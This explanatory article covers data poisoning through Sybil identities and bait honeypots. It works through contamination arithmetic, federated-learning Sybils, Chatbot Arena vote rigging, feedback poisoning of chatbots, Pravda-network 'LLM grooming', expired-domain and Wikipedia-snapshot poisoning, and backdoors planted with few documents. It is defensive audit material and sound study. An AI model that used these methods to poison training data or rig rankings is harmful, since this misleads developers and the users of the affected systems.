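# Sybil attacks and honeypots against learning systems: how planted data skews what a system learns, and how to defend against it

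## How Sybils and honeypots distort what a system learns

A machine learning system learns from examples, such as emails that users have marked as spam, ratings that customers have left, or pages that a crawler has collected from the web. When outsiders supply the examples, some may have a motive to supply misleading ones. Security researchers use the term poisoning for deliberately changing what a system learns by changing its training data or the updates that go into its training. One way to do this is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent sources so that its contributions count many times over. A source is whatever the system counts as one contributor, whether an account, a device, a website or a person who labels data. Another way is to use a honeypot as bait, placing material where the system will collect it instead of sending it to the system directly. Neither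 method requires breaking into the software, since the learning algorithm runs as its designers intended but on misleading data.

### Why a model copies its data

The standard theory of learning, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, set it out, starts from a fixed but unknown probability distribution D that generates cases, each a pair of an input x and its correct output y. The learner looks for a function h with the smallest expected loss, meaning the smallest penalty for wrong predictions on average over D. Nobody knows D, so the algorithm minimises the average penalty on the n training examples instead:

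(1/n) · Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With enough examples, the two averages are close together for every candidate function, so a function that does well on the sample will also do well on D. This argument assumes that the examples come from D. If they come from another distribution, the same argument applies to that distribution instead, and collecting more data makes the model more accurate on it rather than on D.

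The true distribution is how often each kind of case occurs in the world the system is meant to serve, and the training distribution is how often each kind occurs in the data the system learns from. Suppose a model must output a probability q that a customer is satisfied, and a share p of its training examples come from satisfied customers. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, its average loss is −p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q), which is smallest at q = p. The best-fitting model therefore returns the frequency in the training data, whatever the true frequency is.

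An ordinary test will not reveal the difference. Developers usually measure accuracy on a held-back part of the collected data, which assumes that training data, test data and the cases met in use share one distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and regard coping with its failure as the central problem of secure learning. Papernot and colleagues likewise trace most attacks to a mismatch between the training distribution and the one in use. If planted data entered the pool before the developers split it, the test portion contains about the same share of planted data as the training portion, and a poisoned model can score very well. A defender needs a comparison from outside the pool, such as a small reference sample whose origin the defender has verified.

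Language models complicate the rule somewhat because, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes, they tend to prefer the correct answer when trained on contradictory documents. Its experiments used models of 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would favour the correct solution half the time. The paper also notes that pairwise comparisons can suggest a preference for truth where there is none. If half the examples are correct and the errors take N different forms, a frequency-matching model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.5/N, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Innocent mistakes tend to scatter in this way, but a coordinated attacker can put all the weight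 on one false answer. A defender would be unwise to count on the model's preference for correct answers to make up for that.

### The contamination model

The simplest description of planted data is a mixture:

observed = (1 − ε) · true + ε · planted

Here ε is the contamination share, which is the fraction of sources (or of samples, where stated) that the attacker controls. "Planted" is the distribution the attacker chooses for that fraction.

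The total variation distance measures how far the observed distribution has moved. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a list of possible outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common.

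In an invented example, 70% of all the people who bought a certain kettle are satisfied and 30% are not. An attacker controls 20% of the ratings and makes them all negative. The share of satisfied ratings in the data is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56, and the share of dissatisfied ones is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. Each share has moved by 0.14, so the total variation distance between the observed and true distributions is ½ × (0.14 + 0.14) = 0.14. The mixture formula gives the same figure. Subtracting "true" from both sides leaves observed − true = ε · (planted − true), so the distance is ε times the distance between the planted and true distributions, here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. It can never exceed ε, and the attacker gets closest to that limit by planting only what is rare in reality.

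The distance can be small over the whole dataset but large in one part of it. If 100 documents in a million discuss a particular medicine, adding 100 planted documents about it brings ε to only about 0.01%, yet they make up half of what the system reads about the medicine. The theory offers no protection here because, as Papernot and colleagues note, its guarantee covers only the average loss, so a model can be badly wrong about rare cases and still get a high test score. A defender should therefore track both ε and the poison count, which is the absolute number of planted items regardless of dataset size. How much error a given ε or poison count produces depends on the learning method.

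It also matters whether ε counts sources or samples. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, studied 247 computers that jointly trained a detector of suspicious program launches. In 24 hours the machines reported about 22.5 million launches. A single machine, 0.4% of the sources, reported 5.6 million of them, or 25% of the samples. The researchers regard such differences in volume as normal. But anyone who took over that machine would control a quarter of the data from the start, and a defence that limited only the number of dishonest machines would count it as only one in 247.

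### False content, false proportions and innocent bias

Kirichenko and colleagues describe poisoning as the injection of "mislabelled or mis-distributed data", and the two kinds need different defences. A mislabelled item has false content, as when someone rates a kettle they never owned or marks a harmless email as spam. Someone who knows the facts can, at least in principle, find the fault by examining the item.

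Mis-distributed data can mislead a system even when every item is true. An attacker might collect genuine complaints about a kettle and leave out the genuine praise. Fact-checking the complaints would not reveal the problem, because each one is true. A defender can detect the skewed proportions only by comparing how often things occur in the data with how often they should.

Proportions can also be wrong without an attacker. If owners of broken kettles write reviews more often than owners of working ones, honest reviews will make the kettle look worse than it is. The size of this sampling bias is called heterogeneity, written η, and it measures how far the honest sources' own distributions are from the true one. Strictly, the first part of the mixture formula should therefore have "honest" instead of "true", since the two are the same only when the honest sources taken together are representative.

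A defender who has measured an innocent bias can often correct for it by reweighting the sources, though the weights may need updating as habits change. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it, will actively work to defeat the correction. Innocent variation also gives an attacker cover. In one trial, Kirichenko and colleagues added 9,047 planted events to more than 22 million real ones, and to the eye the distribution of the detector's scores looked almost the same before and after. Any remaining difference could have come from ordinary change between two rounds of training. Their detector was a simple statistical model, but the difficulty remains with larger ones. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that finding poisoned data in a large training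 corpus may be very difficult.

### The Sybil attack

A Sybil is one of several sources that look independent but belong to the same party. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* introduced the term for the forging of multiple identities in a computer network. Douceur credits Brian Zill with suggesting the name, which comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

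Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files and do work for one another without a central server. Such a system guards against dishonest machines by giving the same file or task to several machines. This redundancy helps only if the machines belong to different parties. A system that can distinguish only identities may pick the same party several times, and the copies then give no protection. Learning from many people relies on redundancy in the same way. An average over a thousand raters is safe from one dishonest rater because that rater supplies only one rating in a thousand, but with Sybils the same person can supply many. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, no large system can exclude Sybils under realistic conditions.

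In the kettle example, 1,000 honest buyers each leave one rating from one account, and 700 are satisfied and 300 are not. An attacker opens more accounts and gives a negative rating from each. To hold a share ε of all accounts when n are honest, the attacker needs n·ε/(1−ε) accounts. A 20% share therefore takes 1,000 × 0.2/0.8 = 250 accounts, and a majority takes 1,001. The figures are invented for illustration.

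| Attacker's accounts | Attacker's share of accounts | Satisfied, according to the data | Distance from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| 250 | 20% | 56% | 0.14 |
| 401 | 28.6% | just under 50% | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | just over 50% | 35% | 0.35 |

In the third row, the attacker's 401 accounts are still far from a majority, but negative ratings now outnumber positive ones by 701 to 700 because 300 honest buyers were already dissatisfied. A system that reports only the majority verdict would reverse its answer at that point. The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how divided the honest sources already are, so it is a poor rule to treat a system as safe on a close question just because the attacker controls less than half of the accounts.

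Douceur gives a rule of thumb for how much multiple identities weaken a defence. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of dishonest identities, and each dishonest party can present g identities, then the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of dishonest parties. With φ at 20% and g at 250, that fraction is 0.08%, so the defence fails if roughly one person in a thousand is dishonest.

### Three uses of the word "honeypot"

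In computer security, a honeypot is usually a decoy machine or file with no legitimate use. It looks attractive to intruders and lets the defender watch what they do. Writers on machine learning can mean at least three things by the word, and the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for it that settles which meaning is correct.

A honeypot can be bait for a learning system. In a bait honeypot, an attacker plants material so that the system will collect it, for example a web page written for crawlers that gather training text. Bait does not require Sybils, since one well-placed page may be enough, but an attacker can easily combine the two by running many websites that appear to confirm each other.

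A honeypot can be a defender's trap. For example, a company that pays people to label images may slip in some whose correct labels it already knows, to see who gets them wrong. Here, an item with a known answer that a defender plants to expose dishonest contributors is called a trap task. It helps protect the data, unlike bait, which corrupts it.

"Honeypot" can also mean an ordinary decoy system whose records later become training data. A security team might run a fake server, log what intruders do on it and train an intrusion detector on the logs. An intruder who recognises the decoy can write part of the training set. Even without such an intruder, the logs are unintentionally biased because they contain only the people whom the decoy fooled.

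### Attacks on training and attacks on a finished model

Barreno and colleagues, who worked mainly with spam filters, sorted attacks along three independent axes, which gives eight classes. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits mistakes the trained model already makes. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the filter, while an availability attack gets harmless input blocked. An attack can also be targeted at a particular input or indiscriminate. Sybils and bait honeypots are causative when they work through training data. Either can be used for integrity or availability attacks, targeted or indiscriminate. For example, an attacker can use false accounts to get one message through a spam filter or to make the filter useless for everyone.

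The current NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, keeps the main division but calls the two groups training-stage and deployment-stage attacks. Availability poisoning now means degrading a model's performance on all inputs, and integrity now covers predictions that serve the attacker's purpose, including targeted errors and backdoors. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The taxonomy also lists the capabilities an attacker needs. One is training data control, the power to insert or modify some of the training samples, which an attacker can gain through Sybils or bait.

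An attacker who disguises a spam message to fool a finished filter hasn't changed the filter, so the next message needs a new disguise. Poisoning changes the model itself, so, as Kirichenko and colleagues stress, the fault affects every user and persists until someone retrains the model on clean data. Some planted material can serve in attacks at both the training and deployment stages. A web page may poison a model if a crawler collects it for training. If a finished chatbot fetches the same page while answering a question, any hidden instructions in it amount to what Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, a deployment-stage attack that leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

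According to the NIST taxonomy, poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases all involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mis-train Gmail's spam filter. Contributors to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, caused it to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar but not identical samples. Developers of large language models have since given attackers more opportunity by collecting text from many public sources, where an attacker can publish a page without having an account with the developer.

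Federated learning gives attackers another way in. In this method, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, every participating client trains it further on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, this keeps sensitive data where they are, the updates are usually much smaller than datasets, and the clients do part of the computing. But the server cannot inspect the training examples. A dishonest client can train on false data (data poisoning) or send an update that no training run produced (model poisoning). Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks which degrade the whole model usually need a large percentage of the clients, and that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients do not take part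 regularly. An attacker who can register clients at will can get around both limits by adding enough clients and having them take part regularly.

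## Find where one party can pose as many

Wherever a learning system accepts data from outsiders, someone may be able to contribute under many names. Attackers can do this with false clients in federated learning, and rating sites, traffic maps and web crawlers have the same weakness in other forms. A defender should list all these openings before choosing a defence, because a strict check at one achieves little if an attacker can easily get in through another.

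### Four questions to ask about each opening

1. What does the system count as one source? The designers usually had a person or an organisation in mind, but the software may count accounts or domain names.
2. What does one more source cost an attacker? A check that takes an honest user two minutes may cost an attacker almost nothing once a program can pass it.
3. How much weight does a new source get, and can it raise that weight by sending more data?
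4. Does the system keep each source's history? With records, a defender can trust newcomers less and can remove a Sybil's past contributions after catching it. The records lose much of their value if a source can shed a bad one by rejoining under a new name.

The answers give a rough price for an attack. The earlier count of n·ε/(1−ε) Sybils for a share ε assumed that all sources carry equal weight. If each Sybil costs c and counts only w times as much as an honest source, the price of that share is

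c · n · ε / ((1 − ε) · w)

In the kettle example, the attacker needed 250 accounts for a 20% share. At an invented price of 10 cents each, they cost $25. If the site accepts ratings only from buyers and the kettle costs $30, the cost rises to $7,500, less whatever the attacker recovers by returning or reselling the kettles. Giving new accounts a tenth of the normal weight multiplies either cost by ten.

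The n in the formula counts only the honest sources on the question under attack, and it can be tiny even in a huge system. If only eight people have rated the kettle, two false accounts make up 20% of the raters. An audit should therefore look for the questions with the fewest honest sources as well as the identities that are easiest to create.

The table gives typical answers for six openings as a starting point. An auditor should replace them with what the system being audited actually does.

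| Opening | One source | Main cost of another | Weight | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product ratings | An account | Sign-up, sometimes a purchase | Usually one rating per product | Kept under the account |
| Crowdsourced labels | A worker's account | Passing the platform's identity checks | Grows with the tasks completed | Usually an approval record |
| Traffic maps | A device running the app | Very little if software can imitate a phone | High on an empty road | Varies |
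| Federated clients | A registered client | Registration, sometimes a device key | Often grows with the amount of data reported | Only if the server tracks clients between rounds |
| Feedback and votes | An account or browser session | Sign-up or a test for bots | One vote, though its effects can spread | Weak without a login |
| Websites | A domain name | A domain and automated text | Grows with pages and search rank | Lost when the operator changes domain |

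### Ratings, labels and phones

Hotel reviews show how much the local sample size matters. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Online Visibility*, Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas (2016) took more than 2.3 million reviews of 4,709 hotels in 17 cities and calculated the effect of adding false ones. They measured a hotel's visibility by its place in the review-based ranking and by the features that customers could search for and find in it. In some markets, 50 false reviews were enough for a hotel to overtake every competitor. Depending on the setting, either praising one's own hotel or attacking competitors could be up to 40% more effective than the other, so a site that looks only for suspicious praise would miss the attacks on competitors. The study used stored data, so its false reviews did not have to get past a live site's filters, which would make a real attack harder.

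For crowdsourced labels, the main obstacle used to be that a person with ten accounts still had to do ten people's tasks. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. The platforms that recruit people to label data often recruit them for surveys too, and *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Seven national polls before the 2024 US election were so close that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents to each would have changed the predicted winner. Generating the answers costs about five cents per completed survey, but an attacker would also need accounts that the platform accepts, which now make up most of the cost.

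Traffic maps have a similar problem with devices. Waze estimates congestion from the positions and speeds that drivers' phones report. Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, found that Waze's servers had no strong way to check that a report came from a real phone in a real car. They wrote software that imitated the app, and a single server could simulate 1,000 "ghost" vehicles at once. Even one could report false congestion and make Waze reroute drivers. On a quiet road there may be no honest phone to contradict it, and n is then close to zero. The experiment is ten years old, so anyone auditing such a service today would have to repeat it to find out whether the service counts phones or only messages that claim to come from phones.

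### Votes and feedback on language models

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates a rating for every model from all the votes. When researchers examined it in early 2025, people could vote without an account.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how many false votes it would take to promote a chosen model. The site had more than 190 models, and any one of them appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons. An attacker can also use the other comparisons, because the ratings depend on one another and a vote between two other models can move the chosen model up or down. In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, an attacker who did this improved a model's rank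 with only hundreds of new votes, less than 0.06% of the total. So few votes were enough because neighbouring models often have nearly equal ratings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, reached a similar estimate of roughly a thousand votes and worked with the site's developers on countermeasures.

Votes can also alter the model itself. Many chatbots let users approve or disapprove of an answer, and a developer may use these votes in preference training, which makes approved kinds of answer more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no other access could plant false facts, insecure programming habits and fake financial news in this way. The planted content later appeared in answers to people who had not typed the attacker's prompts. This was a laboratory experiment,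 and a commercial service may filter or dilute feedback in ways it did not reproduce.

A user who writes the prompt and then rates the answer has more power than someone who votes on a fixed ballot, because the prompt influences the answer. Limiting the number of votes per account is not enough if the account can also choose what it votes on. An auditor should check how many different users gave feedback on each narrow subject, and whether the same users wrote the prompts for the answers they approved.

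### Federated clients and the kinds of Sybil

In the usual form of federated learning, the server averages the clients' changes to the model, weighting each by n_k/n, where n_k is the number of training examples client k holds and n is the total across all clients. Unless the server can verify n_k, a client can gain weight by exaggerating it. If the server weights all clients equally instead, an attacker can gain weight by registering more clients.

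Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, classified Sybils along three dimensions. They assumed that the attacker can join only through the normal interface, and that either there are no checks on accounts or devices or the attacker can bypass them. Under these conditions, adding Sybils gives the attacker more influence but no more information, since every client receives the same shared model and none can see another's update.

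One dimension is the data behind the updates. Clones all train on the same dataset, act-alikes train on different ones, and clowns send artificial updates that need not come from any data. Clones' updates tend to resemble one another more than honest updates do, and FoolsGold, a defence by the same researchers, relies on that similarity. Act-alikes are harder to detect this way because honest clients also have different data. Clowns can send updates of any size or direction, so defending against them requires limits on what a single update can do.

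The second dimension is coordination. Uncoordinated Sybils rely on outnumbering honest clients, members of a swarm exchange information occasionally, and puppets synchronise in every round. Puppets can divide a large change into many small ones, or vary their updates so that they look unrelated. A test that examines each client separately could pass every puppet, so the server also needs to examine clients' combined behaviour. In 2020, Fung and colleagues found that most published attacks used uncoordinated Sybils, which are fairly easy to defend against compared with coordinated ones, so a defence tested only on them may not stop puppets.

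The remaining dimension is churn, meaning how often Sybils leave and return. Remainers stay and can build up a good reputation, while churners rejoin under new identities to escape a bad one. A server that distrusts newcomers hinders churners but may come to trust remainers too much. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an "on-off" attack that exploits this trust. A client behaves well until the server trusts it, poisons the model for a while, then behaves well again to recover its standing. The server should therefore give a client only limited extra weight for a good record.

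More recent work has made it easier to supply Sybils with training data. A false client needs data if it is to train normally, and earlier attackers often had to share real data among their Sybils, which takes considerable resources and may be impractical when the data are private. In *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Zhu, Wu and colleagues replaced the shared data with synthetic images. Each compromised client computed altered versions of a few of its own images (32 in the standard setup) and passed them to its Sybils, which then trained on them in the same way as honest clients.

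The experiment began with 50 clients. The attacker had compromised 20 of them, and each created five Sybils, so there were 100 Sybils and 30 honest clients. The attacker tried to make the shared model mistake one class of image for another while still classifying the rest correctly, and attacked only during the last 50 rounds of training. When data differed strongly between clients, the model put 92.42% of the targeted images in the attacker's chosen class for handwritten digits, 80.43% for clothing pictures and 63.74% for small colour photographs. On the clothing pictures and photographs, a rival method misled the model more often but reduced its overall accuracy more, which would make that attack easier to notice.

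An attacker therefore no longer needs a separate dataset for every Sybil, so a defender cannot rely on the difficulty of getting data to limit their number. The synthetic images also keep the labels of the pictures they came from, so even if the server could inspect them, it would not find the wrong labels that are a familiar sign of planted data. However, Zhu and colleagues found that compromising more clients strengthened the attack faster than adding Sybils to each one, because it gave the attacker more real data. Protecting genuine devices would thus weaken the Sybils too.

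The figures probably overstate the danger to a large service, because the attacker controlled 40% of the original clients, every client took part in every round, and the server used weighted averaging with no robust aggregation. Every test used between five and nine Sybils per compromised client, so it is also unclear how well the attack would have worked without Sybils.

### Websites that pose as independent outlets

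On the web, creating a new source can require no more than a domain name and some automated text. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It is separate from the Russian newspaper of the same name. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited the network's effect on chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

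According to the AI Incident Database (2025), which reprinted the audit in full under the same title, the network launched in April 2022, and Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network's sites address different countries and themes and look independent of one another, but they only copy Russian state media, officials and sympathetic commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated their output at 3.6 million articles a year.

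Hardly anyone reads these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, against about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the intended audience was software, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in the hope that large language models will absorb and repeat it. Its staff called this only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Low readership fits that explanation, but also fits a propaganda operation that failed to attract readers.

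Two audits in spring 2025 produced very different figures for how often chatbots repeated the network's claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports the second audit.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
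| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the network | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) |

Much of the gap may come from differences in method. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user trying to produce misinformation, and its analysts counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even with a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no with an explanation and sources, and counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules. But their own sample is narrower than it looks, because the 416 answers come from only 13 questions. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users will meet these claims.

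NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24% on the network's claims. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor corrected the claim, so the comparable March figure is about 52%, not 33%. The drop may be a real improvement, or the two rounds may have used different claims.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the links come mainly from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links to the network appeared in answers about narrow claims, such as 13 supposed Pentagon weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. If grooming had worked, the researchers say, the links should have turned up across all kinds of question. Nearly all the links came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, and only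 four of the 34 answers used the links to support a false claim.

The pattern is good evidence that scarcity matters, but it does not rule out deliberate planting. A data void is a question with a very small n in the price formula, so a few planted pages can dominate. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network aims at such gaps, because it republishes material whether or not other media have covered the subject. Such indiscriminate republishing will still fill many gaps. Other operators may target gaps deliberately, a possibility that *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also raises. The explanation affects the remedy, because reliable reporting can fill a gap that nobody is targeting, but an attacker who is looking for gaps can move on to the next one.

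Nearly all of this evidence concerns live search. A chatbot that links to a particular article has usually fetched it while preparing the answer, and blocking the site would immediately prevent that. Text learned in training leaves no such link. At least 95 of the roughly 151 NewsGuard answers that repeated a claim did not link to the network, but this doesn't prove that the claims came from training, because two of the chatbots never gave sources and the same claims were available elsewhere. Neither audit examined training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found a plausible way for the network's text to enter training data, since Wikipedia editors had repeatedly cited the network and many developers train on Wikipedia. How much of the text reached a model this way is unknown.

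Better evidence about training comes from ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) concludes from six studies that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. One of the six compares countries and finds that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is only correlational, but another study tested the cause directly. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026), further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. State broadcasters are not Sybils when they publish under their own names, but the Pravda network copies such outlets, so the same text can enter a dataset under dozens of other names.

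Li and colleagues also measured how much state media two large collections of web text contain. In English the share was only 0.19% in 2025, but in Uyghur it was 17.8%. Among the English state-media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mostly because independent outlets had begun to block web crawlers, so the government-controlled share grew without any attacker adding a page. An audit of web data should therefore record which sources have disappeared as well as which have arrived.

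Operators can evade a blocklist of known propaganda domains by switching to new ones. A blocklist can also miss propaganda on mainstream sites. In *SWARM* (2026), a collection of 2,183 search results in nine languages that trained reviewers labelled by hand, a blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because many of them were on such sites. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, removed blocked domains from the training data for a European language model, but propaganda remained in the Russian text. They then sorted the documents by topic and deleted whole groups about geopolitics, war, history and LGBT issues, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. This presumably removed honest writing on those subjects as well, and a model with little reliable text on a subject may be easier to mislead when it later searches the web.

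Recent campaigns can run from a single website. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes one that presented itself as an American think tank, but an advertising firm had built it under subcontracts from the Israeli government worth nearly a million dollars. In nine days it published a hundred reports containing more than half a million words, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. Marketers disagree about how well such methods work against companies. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, one agency head says that planted reviews and forum posts have little effect on established brands because chatbots draw on many other sources about them. He offered no measurements, but his reasoning agrees with the price formula. A little-known company has far fewer honest sources, so the same campaign could make up most of what a chatbot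 finds about it.

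## Find where the system can be lured to planted data

A rating site receives data from its users, but a crawler collects text from page to page, and some learners select which cases people will label. An attacker who knows how a crawler or one of these learners selects data can plant material where the system will find it, often without an account or a registered device.

Selection can multiply the attacker's share. Suppose planted items make up a share ε of everything within the system's reach, and the system is r times as likely to take a planted item as an honest one. The planted share of what it takes is then

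ε·r / (ε·r + 1 − ε)

If a system picks at random, r = 1 and the planted share stays at ε. If r were 10, planted items that made up 1% of the pool would make up 0.10/1.09, or about 9%, of the training data. An auditor should therefore find out which features make the system prefer one item to another, and whether an outsider can imitate them.

### Crawlers go where other people's links lead

A crawler downloads pages from a list of web addresses and adds the links it finds to that list, so the owners of those pages decide much of where it goes next. They can also send it different content from what a person would see, because a server can often tell a crawler from a browser. A developer who checks a doubtful source in a browser may see a harmless page, so it is safer to inspect the stored copy that went into the dataset.

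Attackers can also plant data when they can predict where and when a system will collect it, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers of large image collections often distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names on the list lapse after it is compiled, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The researchers estimated that less than $100 would have bought control of about one image in 10,000 in some of the largest collections of the time, or 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

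Their other main example was Wikipedia, which many developers download as a regularly scheduled snapshot. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the snapshot can remain in that copy permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered several percent of the articles this way. They measured these vulnerabilities without poisoning any dataset. Later experiments planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes with about 250 documents, so the 2023 figure of one item in 10,000 may matter more than it seemed to at the time.

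An auditor can check for both weaknesses without staging an attack. The records should show whether each dataset contains the material itself or only web addresses for it, who owns those addresses now, and whether an outsider could have predicted when the material would be collected.

### Decoy pages that waste a crawler's time

Website owners have begun to set out decoys for crawlers. The best-documented is AI Labyrinth, from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), when the software suspects that a crawler is ignoring a site's instructions not to crawl, it adds links that human visitors can't see, which lead into a maze of AI-generated pages. The stated aim is to waste the crawler's time and computing power without alerting its operator, because operators tend to change their methods once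 they notice a block.

Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation, so it based the text on scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site being crawled. If the text is accurate, a model trained on it would not learn false statements, but its training data would be skewed toward machine-written general science and away from what the site's owner had published.

Cloudflare said that the maze significantly reduces a crawler's ability to gather useful training text, but it published no measurement of the effect on a trained model. It also reported in its announcement that AI crawlers made more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all the web requests it handled, but this figure does not show how many requests entered the maze. All customers, including non-paying ones, could switch the feature on, and Cloudflare still offered it in August 2026, according to its documentation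 page, *AI Labyrinth*.

The hidden links carry a "nofollow" tag, which means crawlers should not follow them, and Cloudflare does not show them to crawlers it has verified. A crawler that obeys such tags should therefore rarely enter the maze. Other decoys may not make these exceptions. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an English-language article, describes Nepenthes, a program that leads crawlers through an endless loop of links and feeds them meaningless data. This text could harm a model if enough of it entered the training data, but a developer can probably recognise it more easily than fluent prose.

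### Pages meant to corrupt a model

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, aims to sabotage AI models by getting crawlers to collect poisoned training data, Futurism reported. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the organisers ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful material, and also want to draw attention to how vulnerable the models are. A source quoted by The Register, a technology news site, said the project's members work for large US AI companies, according to Futurism. If so, they may know more than most outsiders about how developers collect and clean their data.

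Poison Fountain can succeed only if crawlers collect the pages, the pages survive the developers' cleaning, and the models then give worse answers. Neither report shows that any of this has happened or says how many websites have joined. There is no public evidence that the project has damaged a trained model.

The same is true of the wider movement. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who upload false material and artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade, but it names no commercial model that they have harmed. It points out that developers filter and review their data before training. It suggests that specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be easier to poison because they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks. This concern is reasonable, but hospitals and banks may also take less of their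 data from the open web.

AI companies' silence about poisoning is weak evidence that the attacks have failed. Rambler notes that most large AI companies rarely comment on it, and that OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter attempts. A developer would have nothing to announce if it missed the poison, and might not say anything even if it found and removed it.

The Reddit group r/poison has visibly affected an AI system's answers, though probably not its training. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reported that the group had gained 46,000 followers since January. Its members discuss data poisoning, and some publish invented stories in the first-person style that developers are thought to value. One coordinated campaign claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For some time, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated this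 to people who asked whether he was dead.

By the time Gray's article appeared on 19 August, DuckDuckGo seemed to have corrected the summary. Because the false claim appeared and disappeared within eleven weeks, in a feature that summarises search results, the system probably read the posts while preparing its answer rather than learning them in training. The follower count is a poor measure of the threat because most followers may only read, while a few people with many accounts could write most of the posts.

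A Reddit spokesperson told Gray that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much planted text Reddit missed or how much crawlers copied before it was removed. A developer who collects posts soon after they are published may keep material that moderators delete a day later.

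### Planted pages in training and in live search

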